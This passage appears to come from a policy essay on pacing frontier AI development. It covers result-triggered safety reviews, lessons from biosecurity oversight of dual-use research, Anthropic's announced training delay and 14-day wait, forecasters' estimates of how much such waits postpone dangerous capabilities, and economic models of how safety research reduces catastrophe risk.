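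Some safeguards take longer to build than the likely time between a bet's first success and its first use, so a company has to start on them before it knows which bet will succeed. That time was 10 to 15 months for OpenAI's reasoning models, but may have been as short as 52 days for its long-running ones. A test that takes two weeks can wait for the first good result, but work such as protecting weights from theft, isolating test machines and recording every agent's actions usually has to start earlier.

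These are the most expensive items, but many projects can share them. If such a safeguard is late, it can delay a project. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic postponed a major training run by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

### Acting on early results

A company can require a safety review when a project achieves a certain result, instead of when someone plans a release. The project's leader chooses that result in advance, such as beating the best existing method on a hard benchmark. A request from a colleague outside the team to use the model should also trigger the review. A safety researcher then spends a few days testing the model while the team keeps working. A review of OpenAI's reasoning models could have begun this way in 2023, about a year before METR received them.

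Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law should require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. Assessments at those points would come early enough to prepare, but the requirement could miss a small experiment.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives a more detailed version. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterward, nobody could use that model internally except to test its safety. The period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems with memory, long tasks and groups of agents take longer to appear. The proposal exempts models below a certain level of ability, which limits the burden but would also exempt many surprising experiments.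 A company could set a lower threshold for unfamiliar methods.

Every large run also needs a named person who can stop it without asking anyone, a deputy for when that person is asleep, and a different person who approves the restart. The break-in at Hugging Face supports this, since it began two weeks after on-call staff had seen an alert and let the tests continue. The cost is mostly idle chips. If a run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, twenty half-hour false alarms cost $200,000, while a two-week halt costs $6.7 million. A named person may still make the wrong decision, but nobody can assume that someone else is responsible for making it.

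### How biologists review dangerous research

Biology has tried several of these practices. In 2001, Australian researchers reported an accident with mousepox. They were trying to develop a virus that would control pests by making mice infertile, and they added a gene for an immune signal to mousepox. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox, including some that had been vaccinated. A review of goals would miss this kind of accident. Biologists call such work dual-use because the same result could help protect people or harm them.

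In 2004 the US National Research Council listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, among them making a vaccine ineffective. Review still came late for two teams with US government funding that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In 2011 an advisory board examined the work after the teams had written their papers, when it could only affect who read about the experiments. The board asked the teams to leave out important details, then changed its mind three months later, and both papers appeared in 2012.

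Later US rules moved the review earlier. Under a policy for research institutions that took effect in 2015, scientists had to refer work on any of 15 listed microbes and toxins for review if it produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven effects. Because the policy covered effects that the work actually produced, it applied even to a project with a harmless goal and an alarming result. The institution had 30 days after its review to notify the funder.

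The list was also a weakness. In 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by post. Horsepox was not among the 15 on the list, and the project had private funding. The method mattered because it could also help someone make smallpox. AI companies that test only for named abilities can likewise miss dangerous ones they haven't named.

A separate committee began reviewing the riskiest work on potential pandemic viruses in December 2017, after a funding pause of more than three years. By 2021 it had examined only three projects. It could review only projects that funding agencies referred to it, and an agency that wants a project to go ahead has little reason to refer it. The US government published a broader policy in 2024, but in May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, a presidential order called for a replacement.

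It is hard to tell how many accidents these reviews prevented. Their history still supports using a project's results to trigger a review, and not letting the project's sponsor decide whether anyone else examines it. Biology has one advantage over AI, which is that a public funder can refuse to pay for research, whereas an AI company mostly pays for its own.

### The waiting measures of November 2026

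On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research to make future models more capable.

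Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was moving its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that employees would have reason to speak up if such a public statement were false. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks.

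The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate that the delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would postpone them longer if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up AI research.

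*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports separate runs of the same group's model. The delays to artificial superintelligence (ASI) are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, and roughly estimates the effect.

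| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
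| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, from January 2027 | 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on compute for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to a very rapid acceleration of AI progress | Larsen and Dean |

Amodei wants the law to require the 60- to 90-day wait at first. In September he argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that six more generations of models with a 14-day wait each would give 84 days. He considers that hopelessly little, even on the generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait.

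These estimates measure how much later dangerous systems arrive, not how much better prepared a company is when they do. If Anthropic finishes protecting its weights during the six weeks, it will have improved its security in a way that the two or three days' delay does not reflect. If a bet suddenly succeeds, 14 days is enough to run existing tests but not to invent new ones. The wait also applies only to using models for capabilities research, so it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models.

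### What the pacing models assume about safety research

Time helps only if researchers can turn it into protection, and how fast they do so is the main unknown in the economic models of pacing. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats safety knowledge as a stock, K, that lowers the monthly danger of catastrophe:

danger = (danger from running the current model + danger from moving to a stronger one) × e^(−K)

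Adding 0.69 to K halves the danger. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level of spending removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this rate. Gan derived it from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, which put the chance of catastrophe at 75 per cent if companies go at full speed and about 40 per cent if outside assessors can hold them back. He treated the second case as a 12-month pause and calculated how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to reduce the chance by that much.

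Without any protection, the most capable model in this scenario is 57 times as dangerous as the regulator's limit allows, so safety researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of a company's compute, each halving takes 2.9 months, so all of them take about 17 months. Development can take at most 30 months before a rival catches up. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumed, no rule can meet both the limit and the deadline.

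He also describes a policy that would work at 69 per cent productivity. A company spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models on the normal schedule, but a year late. By then it has four times as much compute, so it can keep to the schedule with a much smaller share and use the rest for safety. Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, and customers lose about 13 per cent of the value of five years of services.

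In Gan's racing model, no company should slow down if safety research adds no knowledge, because going slower then only lengthens the time that people live with dangerous models.

Amodei thinks safety research has become much more productive. He writes that slowing down to study alignment in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, whereas current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. Their disagreement about how long to wait is therefore partly about Gan's unknown rate.

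Gan's main scenario assumes that knowledge gained from today's models protects people equally well from every later one. That is plausible if later models are larger versions of today's, but may be less so if an unlikely bet produces a new method. If the new method made half of the knowledge useless, a company that had just met the limit would reach about 7.6 times the limit (e^(4.05/2), where 4.05 is the stock of knowledge it needed). The same uncertainty affects S in the first calculation, because early work on an unfamiliar method shortens the readiness gap only if it still applies when the method works.

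### Objections

Most bets fail, so a company can reduce waste by spending in stages instead of preparing fully for every bet. In the first example, building tests for all ten projects costs $3 million and prevents $6 million of expected harm, a net gain of $3 million. Suppose the company instead writes ten statements at $3,000 each and builds tests only for the three projects with promising early results. If every eventual success is among those three and waiting loses one of the six months, the company spends $930,000 and prevents $5 million of expected harm, a net gain of about $4.1 million. Staged spending would lose this advantage if successes gave little early sign, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI.

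Leaks are a serious problem for the register. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that stolen research ideas can cause harm even if the company they were stolen from never builds a dangerous model. The statements can leave out how a method works, but the forecasts are worth stealing too. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model within about 130 days of learning that OpenAI's worked. A company should therefore let only a few people see the whole register and show other reviewers only one project at a time. This makes the register somewhat less useful, because fewer people can notice that two projects would break the same safeguard.

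Any required document can also turn into a formality. Westover makes this argument against safety cases. He writes that nobody knows how to show convincingly that a very capable model is safe and that companies are under great pressure to continue, so the likely result is dangerous work that has been formally approved. His criticism applies less to a one-page statement, which only has to identify what would break. A company can also count how often its reviews lead to a new test, a delay or a restriction. If fifty reviews in a row change nothing, either the projects were harmless or the reviewers did not examine them carefully.

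The argument about competitors is strongest when applied to waiting. In Gan's racing model, three competing companies take 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that surpasses human experts, but would take 69 months under a common rule that maximised their joint profits. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and much of the benefit is lost. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 would not change this in the model, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

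Some critics reject the argument anyway. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to lead on safety. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. This argument does not apply to competition between American companies.

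Someone would also have to check that companies follow a common rule. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a rule about waiting requires auditors to see how companies use their chips, since a company could otherwise do the forbidden research on unmonitored chips. But most of the practices described here do not require waiting. A company can write statements, keep a register and isolate its test machines while a project runs at full speed, so a rival that skips these practices saves only money and staff time.

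Safety work can also help a bet succeed. Training on human feedback began as safety research and made ChatGPT possible. A safety researcher who joins a team will probably fix some of the team's bugs, and the team can use a good test for a dangerous ability to measure its progress toward that ability. This is a reason to start with safeguards that do not improve the model, such as isolated machines, complete logs and the authority to stop a run.

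Even these practices could lead a company to take more risks. In Gan's racing model, companies responded to more productive safety research by developing faster, which cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the gain in safety.
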